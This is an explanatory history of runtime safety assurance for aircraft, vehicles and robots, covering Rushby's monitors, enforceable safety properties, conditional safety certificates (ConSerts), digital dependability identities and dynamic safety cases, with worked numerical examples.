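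The sequence of events the investigators found makes this a weaker example than Rushby suggests. The unit had restarted between the two failures, and at start-up its software did not read the record in the maintenance computer's memory that number 5 had failed. A monitor could have checked a narrower assumption, that the unit was using no sensor with a recorded fault. Rushby's general point still holds for faults that leave no record.

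An anomaly monitor might also have detected the problem, since none of the certification tests had reproduced this exact sequence of failures. But number 6 failed only about one second before the upset, so logging the anomaly would not have helped the crew. Only an immediate automatic response could have helped, and Rushby proposes switching the autopilot to another source of air data.

The aircraft already had something similar. Its primary flight computer compared the unit's acceleration readings with those from a secondary unit, and this check reduced the initial pitching. Boeing had kept the check even though analysis and tests during development had indicated that the false outputs could not occur and that the check was therefore unnecessary.

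### Why monitors can only rule things out

In computer science, a "safety property" is a statement that something bad never happens, whether or not the bad thing is dangerous. A "liveness property" is a statement that something good eventually happens. Rushby's *Kernels for Safety?* (1989) concluded that a small trusted component can guarantee the absence of certain "faults of commission", in which a system does something it should not. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) formalized this argument for the case of monitors that observe a system step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule.

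Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on. It can't use knowledge of the future, and if it is going to reject a run of the system, it must do so after a finite number of steps. The rule must therefore be one that a system breaks at some definite point, after which nothing can put things right. Suppose P is the set of acceptable runs, σ is a run, and σ[..i] is its first i steps. P is a safety property if

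σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ P.

"The fuel in this tank never falls below the minimum" is a rule of this kind, because once the level drops below the minimum, the system has broken the rule, whatever happens later. "The pumps eventually transfer fuel" is not such a rule. Even after seven hours without a transfer, the pumps might still start, so no finite record can show that the system has broken the rule.

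Adding a deadline solves part of this problem. Rushby's example is a rule that the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour. If an hour passes without any pumping, the rule is permanently broken, and a monitor can report it.

A monitor that can report a violation can't always prevent it. Schneider notes that a monitor can't enforce a limit in seconds, because it can stop a program but not the passage of time. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), made this precise by separating actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse them. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, because a clock tick breaks that rule and the monitor can't block the tick. A monitor that can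 also add actions, such as starting the pumps, can enforce some rules outside Schneider's limits, as long as its commands get through.

### The Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in engine 1 over the Netherlands. Engine 4 began to lose power a few minutes later. The official investigators found that it recovered once the commander had opened the valves connecting the fuel supplies, although Rushby writes that both engines flamed out. The aircraft landed at Amsterdam on three engines. *Aircraft Accident Report 4/2007* (Barnett, 2007) records that the tanks feeding engines 1 and 4 read zero while more than 25,000 kg of fuel remained on board.

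Two computers controlled the movement of fuel between the tanks. Each rated its own health on a scale from 0 (best) to 7, and the healthier one took control. During the flight, the computer in control lost the outputs it used to command the pumps and valves. It stayed in control, probably because the other computer had a worse rating.

Rushby argues that monitoring the computers' detailed requirements would not have revealed the problem, because the requirements themselves were at fault. The system had failed to do something good, in this case transfer fuel, so he uses the incident to introduce deadlines. According to AAIB's *Report on the Incident to Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2007), automatic transfers stopped at 19:34 and engine 1 lost power at 03:28. A rule requiring a transfer every hour would have raised an alarm by about 20:34, almost seven hours before the engine ran down. The monitor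 could not have prevented the missed deadline, but the crew would have had plenty of time to move the fuel by hand. Rushby uses the hour only as an illustration, and the rule would produce false alarms if healthy aircraft sometimes go longer between transfers.

A monitor is also of little use if its alarm doesn't reach anyone. The A340 had a backup low-fuel signal, a plain "nothing bad happens" check, but the warning computers disregarded it because one of the fuel computers was still producing output. The AAIB recommended that large aeroplanes have a low-fuel warning independent of the systems that control and measure the fuel. European rules already required independent warnings on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but not on large aeroplanes.

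### When the response makes things worse

Automatic responses can be dangerous too. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a violent upset when the display system registered a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such a rate implausible, so the system reset itself. The roll was real, and the pilots lost their instrument displays while they needed them to regain control.

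Rushby concludes that the choice of response should take account of the whole aircraft, since a reset that looks sensible for one component may harm the flight. He would also limit diagnosis to what is needed to choose a response, without distinguishing between faults that call for the same action. A faulty jet engine, for example, leaves only four options: do nothing, reduce power, shut it down, or discharge the fire extinguisher.

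Later engineers have turned such concerns into specifications. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) sets out a framework for robots and similar systems in which each monitored condition has a signal, a threshold, a required response with a deadline, and an authority responsible for resolving the event. Designers also specify what happens when the monitor itself fails.

### Objections to runtime certification

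Rushby acknowledges that monitoring certified software for failures is controversial, because certified software in a critical system should not fail. Earlier attempts to tolerate software faults, such as having several teams write the same program independently, had also disappointed. He replies that serious incidents had happened anyway. The error in the 777's unit was in every version of its software, and the original certification had not detected it. He expected most such failures to come from violated assumptions, including cases where the environment changes but the software does not, which violate the snapshot assumption.

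Two incidents don't show how often certified software fails, and both aircraft landed safely. A third incident followed within months of Rushby's paper. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes how a sensor unit on an Airbus A330 began sending intermittent false values in October 2008, and the flight computers responded by pitching the aircraft down. These cases show that certification doesn't make runtime checks redundant, but they don't show that Rushby's monitors would have caught each fault in time.

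Another objection is that certification requires human judgement, which a program can't supply. Rushby largely agrees, and would move only automated calculations to runtime. People would still decide which harms to consider and how much risk to accept, and would have to examine the models from which the tools generate monitors. But he disagrees that formal logic is therefore out of place in an assurance case. He argues that doubts about whether a sensor works, unlike disagreements about ethics or taste, concern facts, and that engineers can state them as assumptions.

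That reply doesn't settle who decides whether the list from A₁ to Aₙ is complete. Anomaly monitoring only reduces this problem, because an assumption missing from the list may fail without making the software behave unusually.

Rushby also says that runtime methods should not replace checks before deployment. Monitors depend on such checks, because a monitor built from a wrong model will check the wrong thing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) likewise cautions that producing monitors does not in itself amount to runtime assurance. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) supports keeping models of a system up to date during operation and using them for assurance, but it still holds that a substantial part of assurance will always take place during development, however dynamic the system is.

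## 2010 to 2020: Certificates that systems check against each other

Rushby's monitors checked assumptions within a single system. In the early 2010s, researchers at Fraunhofer IESE, a software engineering institute in Kaiserslautern, Germany, studied machines from different manufacturers that first connect in operation. They devised the conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, a machine-readable certificate of what a system guarantees if other systems meet stated demands and monitors supply stated evidence. In *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems* (2013), Schneider and Trapp showed how to write such certificates and convert them into a form that a machine can evaluate. Daniel Schneider (not the Schneider who analysed enforceable policies) concluded in his doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), that the approach was feasible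 but still had limitations.

### When a baler steers the tractor

An open adaptive system is one that other systems can join while it is running and that adjusts to changes in its surroundings. Examples include truck platoons and factory robots that work with different equipment from week to week. Schneider's usual example is a round baler, which picks up rows of cut crop and rolls them into bales. Under a scheme called tractor implement management, the baler's computer can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it. A scanner on the front of the tractor can help by measuring the row ahead.

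If the tractor jerks forward while someone is standing next to it, the cause could be in the tractor, the baler or the scanner. Each manufacturer can assess its own machine, but nobody has assessed the combination that a farmer puts together in the field. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021), first presented in 2015, reports that the applications then on sale worked only for fixed pairs of tractor and implement that the manufacturers had analysed together. This approach is hard to extend, because twenty tractors, thirty balers and ten scanners make 6,000 combinations.

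The cautious alternative is to design each machine for the worst machine it could meet, but this reduces performance. A truck that has to assume the worst about the truck in front will keep a long gap and lose much of the fuel saving that made platooning attractive.

Certifying the sixty machines separately isn't enough either, because machines that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) therefore puts one system in charge of each combination. In the farming example, manufacturers agree that whoever makes the baling application is responsible for the safety of automated baling as a whole. That manufacturer's engineers analyse the hazards of the operation and deal with any causes inside the baler in the usual way. For causes outside the baler, they write conditions for the machines to check in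 the field.

### What a ConSert contains

A guarantee is a safety property that one system offers to others, such as a speed reading accurate to within 2 km/h. A demand is a property that a system needs another system's ConSert to guarantee. Runtime evidence covers other conditions that nobody could check beforehand. It can come from a sensor, such as a thermometer, or from a person who confirms that the installation is correct. Each condition is either true or false, and a tree of AND and OR gates connects the conditions to the guarantee.

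Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, part of an online handbook from 2022, has an example from a robot's workplace. The guarantee G has the label "Far Environment Unoccupied by Humans", and its tree amounts to

G = (Z OR V) AND A

Z means the outer zone around the robot is empty. V means a detected object is approaching at no more than 2 metres per second. A means a health and safety engineer has approved the installation. If someone walks into the outer zone at 1.5 metres per second, Z is false but V is true, so G still holds. This is odd for a guarantee with that label. Without the engineer's approval, G fails whatever the sensors detect.

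A ConSert usually has several guarantees, ranked from best to worst, each with its own tree. The baler's ConSert has three. The best allows full automation anywhere, the middle one allows it only in certain areas, and the default, which is always available, rules out automatic steering and automatic starts.

The middle level is possible because the risk depends on location. The farm-machinery standard ISO 25119 sets levels for how rigorously engineers must guard against a hazard. In Schneider and colleagues' example, protection against an unintended start must meet level d near houses, where bystanders might be present for 1 to 10% of the operating time. Elsewhere, where the figure is 0.1 to 1%, the less strict level c is enough. A baler that can determine its position could therefore use full automation in a remote field even if its partners reach only level c. The positioning would also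 have to be safe, since a map that omitted a new housing estate would be a hazard.

### From assurance case to certificate

Engineers start with an ordinary assurance case for each system. The handbook's main example is a robot arm that picks parts out of boxes while a person brings and removes the boxes. The arm can injure anyone who reaches it before it has stopped. Its engineers can work out how long it takes to stop, but they don't know which sensors a factory will install. Their argument therefore ends with a condition beginning "if another system", and the argument continues in a separate assurance case for the sensors.

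Much of the conversion follows simple rules. The top goal of each assurance case becomes a guarantee, and the conditions that begin "if another system" become demands. Other evidence available only in operation becomes runtime evidence. Engineers use an AND gate where the argument needs all of several points and an OR gate where it needs at least one. Anything they have already established stays only in the assurance case.

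The demand and the guarantee also have to use the same quantity, which in this case is time. The arm demands that nobody can reach it within the next *t* seconds, with *t* long enough for it to stop. The engineers of a laser scanner therefore have to convert the size of the zone it watches into seconds. They assume that people move at 1,600 millimetres per second, and first calculate the distance that the scanner itself uses up:

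S₀ = 1,600 × t₀ + T + Z + C

Here t₀ is the scanner's response time in seconds, T is its measurement tolerance, and Z is extra distance added for reflections. C allows for a reach that the scanner misses and equals 1,200 − 0.4H, where H is the scanner's mounting height. All distances are in millimetres.

If t₀ is 0.095 seconds, T is 100, Z is 0 and H is 300, then S₀ is 152 + 100 + 0 + 1,080 = 1,332 millimetres. A zone of that size gives no warning time. A zone of 2,932 millimetres is 1,600 millimetres larger, so the scanner can guarantee one second of warning, ignoring network delays. If the arm needs 0.9 seconds for its fast mode and 0.4 for its slow mode, it can run fast. When someone steps into the outer part of that zone, an inner zone of 2,132 millimetres may still be clear. The scanner can then guarantee half a second, which is enough only for the slow mode.

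Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument by hand before they issue the certificate, as they would for a conventional certificate. Software then generates the monitor. Fraunhofer IESE says the generated code is about 150 lines long, plus ten lines for each element of the ConSert, which is short enough for a person to review.

### A distance guarantee in numbers

The handbook also has a smaller example that is easy to follow from start to finish. A system offers the guarantee "Distance is kept", with a range of 0 to 5 millimetres, presumably the permitted deviation. Three conditions feed into it:

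- The distance is at most 50 metres (runtime evidence).
- A health and safety engineer has approved the setup (runtime evidence).
- Transmission latency, the delay in sending a message, is at most 5 milliseconds (a demand on whatever network the system joins).

The published file does not specify a gate between them, but the natural reading is that all three must hold. A second guarantee, that the installation is approved, depends only on the engineer's approval.

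When someone connects the systems, software first checks whether they could work together. Fraunhofer IESE calls this composition. The demand and the guarantee must concern the same type of service and the same quantity, and their ranges must fit. For an upper limit such as latency, the guaranteed range must lie inside the demanded one. A network that guarantees 0 to 3 milliseconds matches, but one that guarantees only 0 to 8 does not, because a message might take 7. For a minimum, such as the robot arm's warning time, the demanded range must lie inside the guaranteed one.

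Engineers choose the direction of this comparison for each demand, and the published file appears to have it backwards for latency. Under the handbook's definitions, the file's setting would accept the network with the 8-millisecond limit and reject the faster one. This is probably a slip in an illustration, but reviewers have to catch such mistakes because the software will apply whichever rule the file contains.

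Composition starts with systems that demand nothing from others. The software then adds the rest one at a time and rejects any with a demand that no system already present can meet, so the user has to put the systems in the right order. Two systems that each need a guarantee from the other can't join at all, because neither can be added first.

Once the systems are running, each one's monitor repeatedly evaluates its tree and sends the result to the systems that depend on it. Suppose the network has two guarantees, up to 3 milliseconds in light traffic and up to 8 in heavy traffic. Composition succeeds because the 3-millisecond guarantee meets the requirement. The table shows what can happen afterwards, assuming the engineer has approved the setup.

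| Distance | Actual latency | Network's current guarantee | "Distance is kept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2 ms | Up to 3 ms | Holds |
| 30 m | 7 ms | Up to 8 ms | Lost |
| 30 m | 4 ms | Up to 8 ms | Lost |
| 60 m | 2 ms | Up to 3 ms | Lost |

In the third row, the system loses its guarantee even though 4 milliseconds is within the limit. The network's engineers defined no level between 3 and 8, so the network can't offer 5. The guarantee that the installation is approved holds throughout.

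Monitors also smooth their data by taking a majority vote over recent samples. With a window of three, one slow reading has no effect, but a second cancels the guarantee. This avoids false alarms but adds a delay. At ten samples a second, the rate in one of the handbook's sample programs, the delay is a tenth of a second, during which a person moving at 1,600 millimetres per second covers 160 millimetres. The generated code treats a missing value as false, so missing sensor data can't sustain a guarantee.

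### Digital dependability identities

A ConSert leaves out most of what engineers know about a system, including the analyses and tests behind the certificate. In 2015 Schneider and colleagues proposed a fuller package, the digital dependability identity (DDI). It contains a component's safety and reliability requirements, the argument that the component meets them, the supporting evidence and its demands on other components. The supplier issues the DDI with the component and maintains it throughout the component's life. The researchers called ConSerts an "embryonic" version of the DDI because they covered only safety and were not yet mature.

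DDIs are useful well before a system runs. A brake supplier and a car manufacturer may use different analysis tools, so the manufacturer can't directly load the supplier's fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine. If both companies export to a common format, software can merge the files and help engineers trace how a change to the brakes affects the car's assurance case.

That format is the Open Dependability Exchange (ODE) metamodel. A metamodel defines which elements a file may contain and how they may connect. The arguments follow another standard, the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel. *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (Wei, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) calls this standard the backbone of the ODE. *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues,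 2020) describes the main problem as the lack of formal links between safety arguments and the models that serve as evidence. Kelly and McDermid had met a similar problem when they needed a separate record of how pieces of evidence depended on each other.

An EU project called DEIS developed DDIs further. Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017), in *DEIS*, list partners including General Motors, Siemens and the University of York, where Kelly and Hawkins took part. The project had four industrial examples:

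- a system that monitors a driver's health
- a simulator for automated driving
- the exchange of safety information between trains and trackside equipment
- an app that helps cancer specialists make decisions

Armengaud and colleagues also described stages in which progressively more safety reasoning could move to runtime. ConSerts move the least, since engineers still complete the assurance case during development and leave only "known unknowns" open, such as the latency of a future network. At the next stage, a system would run tests in operation to obtain missing evidence, and later it might change the tests. At the last stage, it would redo its hazard analysis and set new safety goals. Armengaud and colleagues considered this last stage "hardly conceivable" in 2017.

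A successor project, SESAME, ran from January 2021 to December 2023 with about €7 million of public funding, according to *SESAME*, EFFRA's entry in a European manufacturing research portal. It applied the idea to teams of robots and produced "executable" DDIs, which add programs for monitoring, diagnosis and response. ConSerts can combine those programs' results and select what the robot may do. But in 2022 Fraunhofer IESE said that ConSerts were not yet fully integrated into the DDI framework.

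### Two trucks

Reich and colleagues worked through the whole process for a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leader, and a computer controls the follower's speed. The safety goal is that the gap never falls below a safe distance, which they take from a published model for automated driving:

d = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / 2b − v_L² / 2B

The speeds of the follower and the leader are v_F and v_L, and ρ is the follower's reaction time. The follower might accelerate at up to *a* during that time. It might then brake at only *b*, its weakest braking, while the leader brakes at B, its strongest. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

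For each variable, the engineers can assume the worst case or measure the value in operation. They assume the leader never brakes harder than 9.81 metres per second squared, the acceleration due to gravity, and they measure the communication delay and both speeds. The follower has final responsibility because only it can bring the platoon to a safe state if the radio link fails.

The follower's best guarantee, a short gap, requires a communication delay below 300 milliseconds, a reliable reading of its own speed, and a reported leader speed accurate to within 2 km/h. Its second guarantee, a longer gap, allows an error of up to 4 km/h in the leader's speed. The leader can guarantee 2 km/h accuracy only while two independent speed measurements, from the wheels and the engine, both work. If the wheel measurement fails, the leader guarantees only 4 km/h accuracy and the follower switches to the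 longer gap. If the delay rises above 300 milliseconds, neither of the follower's guarantees holds and the platoon has to break up.

Suppose both trucks are travelling at 80 km/h and the follower assumes the leader is slower than reported by the full permitted error. Under the formula, raising that error from 2 to 4 km/h adds about 1.2 metres to the gap, while every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds at least 2.2 metres. Losing the wheel sensor is therefore a minor setback, and dissolving the platoon over it would be wasteful.

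In this worked demonstration, Reich and colleagues derived the trees and explained how they would respond, but reported no measurements of gaps, fuel use or failures on the road. *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems* (Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues, 2019) likewise uses an abstract platoon to illustrate its method of combining prior safety analysis with evidence from operation.

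### Three drones

*Safe, Secure and Dependable Multi-UAV Systems for Search and Rescue Operations* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) reports measured results from SESAME for three drones in simulations and field deployments. The system used a hierarchy of ConSerts. Each drone had a ConSert that determined whether the drone should continue, hold its position, return to base or make an emergency landing. Another level determined whether the remaining drones could take over the tasks of a drone that dropped out.

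In one scenario, a drone's battery overheated after 250 seconds and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the new software, the drone flew back at once for a battery change, which would take an estimated 60 seconds. With the software, it kept flying until its estimated probability of failure reached a preset limit, and finished the mission after about 510 seconds. Availability (the share of time the drone was fit for work) was about 91% with the software and 80% without.

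Nikolaou and colleagues present this as a significant improvement in safety, but the extra availability came from accepting more risk. The preset limit was a failure probability of 0.9, and the drone reached it just as the mission ended, so by the software's own estimate it was then very likely to fail. That risk may be acceptable over an empty field when someone's life depends on the search, but the drone that turned back at once may well have been the safer one.

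The security test better illustrates what ConSerts are for. An attacker sent false messages that pushed a drone off its route. The software detected the attack, the ConSerts switched the drone to another method of navigation, and a nearby drone helped guide it to a safe landing without GPS. This was also a single scenario, so it doesn't show how often the method would succeed.

### Rebuilding the argument after a change

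A ConSert selects from guarantees that engineers approved in advance, and the argument behind those guarantees stays on the engineers' computers. Wei and colleagues thought this was not enough and that autonomous systems would need a safety case they could use at runtime. In 2020, researchers in Berlin introduced dynamic modular safety cases to try to provide one. These combine the 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases with the older practice of dividing a safety case into connected modules. *Design-time Specification of Dynamic Modular Safety Cases* (Mirzaei, Cârlan and colleagues, 2022) gives guidelines for writing them. *Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems* (Cârlan, 2017) had already addressed the problem of safety arguments for systems that cooperate without prior arrangement.

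Their method is for systems that can recombine their parts so freely that engineers can't list every configuration beforehand. Each part provides a "service", and a template called a blueprint defines the service's type and which other services it may contain. Engineers write one module of the safety case for each safety property a service must satisfy. A module for a basic service contains a complete argument with its evidence. A module for a combined service refers to claims in the modules below it, so the safety case has the same structure as the system.

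Suppose a factory robot maps obstacles with a distance sensor, a detection program and a program that draws the map. The sensor fails, and the system proposes replacing it with a sensor on a second robot. Software would replace the old sensor's module with the new one, reassemble the argument that depends on it and check whether it still supports the safety claim. The system would use only configurations that pass this check. Mirzaei and colleagues extended an engineering tool called FASTEN to support such modules, and illustrated them with two factory robots.

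This comes closer to a dynamic safety case than a ConSert does, because the argument itself changes. It is also harder to approve. An authority can examine every variant of a ConSert before the system enters service, but when software assembles the argument from modules later, the authority has to approve the modules and the rules for combining them, and trust that the result will be sound.

Mirzaei and colleagues also assume that the argument for a basic service stays valid, because reconfiguration changes only how the services connect. This repeats the snapshot assumption, since it treats the argument for a distance sensor as still valid after the sensor has collected dust for five years.

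### What engineers still have to foresee

All the variants of a ConSert are fixed at approval, and only the choice between them changes in operation. An authority therefore doesn't have to approve reasoning that might change later, as it would with more ambitious schemes. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* accordingly classes ConSerts as "predefined" certificates. However, a safe combination can still fail the check if it falls between the levels that engineers defined, like the network with a latency of 4 milliseconds.

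Like Rushby's assumptions, the conditions can only be true or false, so a camera in light fog must count as either reliable or unreliable. Schneider and colleagues suggested in 2024 that more powerful versions might calculate with probabilities.

Manufacturers also need a shared vocabulary. If one company writes "latency" and another writes "delay", the software finds no match, even if the network is fast enough. It is more dangerous when two companies use the same name for different things, such as average and maximum latency, because the software would then accept a false match. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to define the terms for each industry. In 2024, Schneider and colleagues still called the need for common information formats and protocols a significant obstacle.

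A ConSert can also be wrong even when all its conditions are true. The robot arm's demand for 0.9 seconds of warning is based on how quickly its brakes worked when engineers tested them. If the brakes wear and need 1.2 seconds, the scanner will still guarantee one second of warning and the software will accept the match, but the arm could hit someone. Engineers could add a condition about the brakes, but only if they foresaw the problem.

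The same applies to hazards that nobody foresaw. In the platoon example, the conditions concern the radio link and the speed measurements, and they could all be true while a car cuts in between the trucks. Reich and colleagues limited their example to the control of speed and distance, and noted that engineers should normally carry out a more systematic hazard analysis. A ConSert also has no rule for revising the argument when a guarantee keeps failing or when an accident happens while a guarantee holds. People would have to notice the problem and write a new certificate.

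### Use in industry

Companies have tried these methods in pilot projects, but there is little evidence of everyday use. Fraunhofer IESE's description of its services for industry, *ConSerts*, offers methods, tools and runtime libraries but names no product that relies on them. Some of the published software was not ready for critical use in 2022. The handbook's sample application runs on a version of a robot operating system that Fraunhofer IESE rules out for safety-critical work. Engineers also had no verified compiler for the generated code, so they could review the code but not fully verify what the machine would run.

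According to the University of York's announcement (2021), SESAME planned five industrial pilots covering healthcare, manufacturing, farming and infrastructure inspection. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, mentions "significant improvements" for robotics engineers and a plan to release all the results as open source. It gives no figures for accidents avoided or certification time saved.

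## 2015: The dynamic safety case

The name "dynamic safety case" comes from a four-page 2015 paper, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Ewen Denney and Ganesh Pai, who worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote it with Ibrahim Habli of the University of York. They presented it at a software engineering conference in Florence, in a track for new ideas and emerging results.

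Rushby's monitors could switch a system to a backup, and a ConSert could withdraw a guarantee, but neither changed the engineers' argument. Denney, Pai and Habli wanted operational data to change the argument as well. Habli spoke about the idea at a seminar in Sweden that June and later set out its parts in slides titled *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*. The slides cite a 2018 article, so some of their detail may be newer than the paper.

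### Aim and attributes

According to Habli, the aim of a dynamic safety case is to continuously compute confidence in the safety of current operations and proactively update the reasoning behind it. He thought this was increasingly necessary because machines were gaining authority and autonomy, adapting their behaviour and communicating more. These changes were making it harder to be certain that systems would operate safely, even in historically stable industries such as aerospace and car-making.

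He lists four attributes of a dynamic safety case:

- **Continuity**: safety is a matter of operation, so the assessment continues for as long as the system is in use.
- **Proactivity**: engineers look for precursors of hazardous behaviour as well as for faults and failures.
- **Computability**: someone can calculate the current level of confidence from operational data.
- **Updatability**: the argument may be only partly developed, because the system is still evolving, but it is well formed and its gaps appear as open tasks.

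Continuity adds little to what the Ministry of Defence already expected of a through-life safety case. Computability is more demanding. Habli suggests, with a question mark, that it needs a high degree of automation and formality.

Updatability is the biggest change from earlier practice. A conventional safety case was supposed to be complete when an authority accepted it, whereas a dynamic one may be unfinished at any time. This better reflects the fact that nobody can fully predict a system's surroundings. But officials signed off the Nimrod's safety case with hazards still open, and leaving tasks open in a dynamic case is only an improvement if someone is required to complete them.

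### A drone in quiet airspace

One sample rule in Habli's slides concerns traffic density, the number of other aircraft in a given area. Denney and Pai had worked on a real safety case in which other air traffic was the main concern. *Assuring Ground-Based Detect and Avoid for UAS Operations*, by Denney, Pai and colleagues, describes a NASA science mission that flew unmanned aircraft in the Arctic. With no pilot on board to look out for other aircraft and avoid them, the mission used a radar on the ground.

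The example below borrows that setting, but its argument and all its numbers are illustrative. A drone surveys sea ice in an area of 20,000 square kilometres. The top claim of its safety case is that the risk of a collision with another aircraft is acceptably low. Two subclaims support it, and the argument needs both:

- Another aircraft comes within 1 kilometre of the drone less than once in ten flight hours.
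- The ground radar detects at least 95% of approaching aircraft early enough for the drone to move away.

The first subclaim depends on an assumption that fewer than *n* other aircraft are in the area on average. The engineers can calculate *n* with a simple model, in which the other aircraft are scattered at random at the drone's altitude. If *r* is the distance that counts as an encounter and *v* is the typical relative speed, then in an hour the drone sweeps a strip of airspace 2*r* wide and *v* long. With N aircraft in an area A, the expected number of encounters per hour is

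E = 2rvN / A

If *r* is 1 kilometre and *v* is 200 kilometres per hour, E is 0.02N. The engineers want E to stay below 0.1 encounters per hour, so N must stay below a threshold *n* of 5. In past summers N averaged 2 aircraft, which gives 0.04 encounters per hour, or one every 25 flight hours.

### Identifying what to measure

Habli divides the work into four steps: identify, monitor, analyse and respond. In the first step, engineers look for assurance deficits, which are gaps in knowledge that limit confidence in a claim. They then map each deficit to one or more assurance variables, which are quantities of the system or its environment that represent it.

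The drone's safety case has at least two deficits. The engineers took their traffic figures from past summers and don't know how busy the area will be next summer. They also tested the radar only in good weather. The assurance variable for the first deficit is the average number of aircraft in the area, which is a property of the environment. The variable for the second is the share of aircraft that the radar detects in time, which is a property of the system.

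A variable can be a poor stand-in for its deficit. An average of four aircraft is below the threshold, but if all four fly back and forth along the drone's survey route, encounters will be much more common than the formula predicts. Engineers also have to repeat this step, because a change to the system, its surroundings or the argument can create new deficits. For example, if they replace the radar, the old test results are no longer evidence of how well it works, whatever the weather.

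### Monitoring

In the second step, engineers express each deficit as something that someone can measure or assess, and collect the data. Habli's diagram includes maintenance data, incident reports and safety management data as well as operational data, so some of it can come from people. In the drone's safety case, the radar can count aircraft, but a technician's log may be the best record of ice on the antenna.

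Habli relates these measurements to leading and lagging indicators. A leading indicator changes before harm occurs, and a lagging indicator records harm that has already occurred. Traffic density is a leading indicator of collisions because the airspace gets busier before they happen. That makes it more useful for proactive safety management than a count of collisions, which for a single drone would probably stay at zero right up to the accident that safety managers want to prevent.

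The engineers also have to choose an averaging period. Suppose a company opens a helicopter base nearby and traffic jumps from two aircraft to eight. A 24-hour average would reach the threshold of five after 12 hours, and a 30-day average would take 15 days. But a brief spike in traffic affects the shorter average more. A rescue exercise with 18 extra aircraft for four hours would also raise the 24-hour average to five, although the area would be quiet again by evening. It would raise the 30-day average only from 2 to 2.1.

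### Analysing the data

In the third step, engineers or their software check whether the data meet the thresholds and update the confidence assigned to the associated claims. This is easy for traffic density, because an average of eight shows that the assumption of an average below five is false.

The radar is harder to check, because even a radar that satisfies the claim will miss some aircraft. Habli suggests Bayesian reasoning, again with a question mark. Bayesian reasoning starts with a degree of belief in each possibility and adjusts it according to how well that possibility predicts the data. For simplicity, suppose the engineers consider only two possibilities: the radar detects 95% of aircraft in time, as the safety case claims, or only 80%. They start with 90% confidence in the claim. Over the next week, 20 aircraft that broadcast their positions come near the drone, and the radar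 misses three of them.

If the claim is true, the probability of exactly three misses in 20 is about 0.06. If the lower figure is true, it is about 0.21. The new confidence in the claim is

(0.9 × 0.06) / (0.9 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.21) ≈ 0.72

Three misses have therefore reduced the engineers' confidence in their claim about the radar from 90% to about 72%, though the claim may well be true.

They also have to combine confidence across claims, which is hard because claims can depend on each other. Suppose the drone had two detection methods, either of which would be enough, and the engineers had 10% doubt about each. If the doubts are unrelated, the probability that both methods fall short is only 1%. If ice could defeat both at once, that probability could be as high as 10%. Data on each method alone don't show which figure is right.

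### Two rules for responding

The last step is to change the system or its environment and, when necessary, the safety case. Update rules determine what happens. Each has a condition and an action, and Habli gives two examples in a formal notation. In simplified form, the first is

not (traffic density < n) ⇒ for each element y that depends on this assumption, replace y with nothing

In plain language, if traffic is no longer below the limit, software removes every branch of the argument that relied on light traffic. The second rule is

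confidence(X) < m ⇒ for each item of evidence E behind X, create an urgent task for an engineer to inspect E

If confidence in part of the argument falls below a chosen level, an engineer gets an urgent task to reconsider the evidence for it.

When traffic over the sea ice reaches the threshold, the first rule deletes the subclaim that encounters are rare, together with the traffic surveys beneath it. The remaining radar subclaim is not enough to support the top claim. Kelly and McDermid had engineers trace this kind of damage by hand and then decide which of the marked elements were really affected. Here the engineers make that decision earlier, when they write the rule. If *m* is 80%, the fall to 72% triggers the second rule, and an engineer has to look again at the radar's test results.

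Neither rule grounds the drone, because the first only changes the argument and the second only creates work. The engineers would need another rule, or a person with the authority to cancel flights. Habli bases update rules on how the new data affects confidence, the responses already planned, the level of automation and the urgency of the response. Cancelling the day's flights is urgent and takes one phone call, while rewriting the argument can wait a week.

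Suppose the engineers then find that only three aircraft are usually in the area in the early morning. The formula gives 0.06 encounters per hour, or about one in 17 flight hours, which is within the limit. They change the operation by restricting flights to those hours, and they change the argument by restoring the deleted subclaim with the narrower assumption that fewer than five aircraft are present during permitted hours.

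Both sample rules are cautious. The first removes support and the second calls in a person, so neither lets software write a new justification for flying. An authority nervous about arguments that change after approval might accept rules like these, because they can't make the safety case claim more than it did at approval. A rule that restores branches would need more scrutiny. If traffic fell back to two aircraft, the engineers would probably want to know why it had quadrupled before the subclaim was restored.

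However, once the branch is deleted, the current version of the argument no longer shows what used to support the top claim, and the engineers need an older version to repair it. Crossing out the assumption instead, as later versions of GSN allow, would leave the damaged branch visible.

### The parts of the framework

Habli lists five elements of a dynamic safety case. The table shows what each could be for the drone.

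| Element | Role | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument structure with metadata | States the claims and how they connect, with extra information about the elements | The top claim, its two subclaims, the assumption and the evidence |
| Confidence structure | Relates confidence in one part to confidence in others | A calculation linking the radar data to the top claim |
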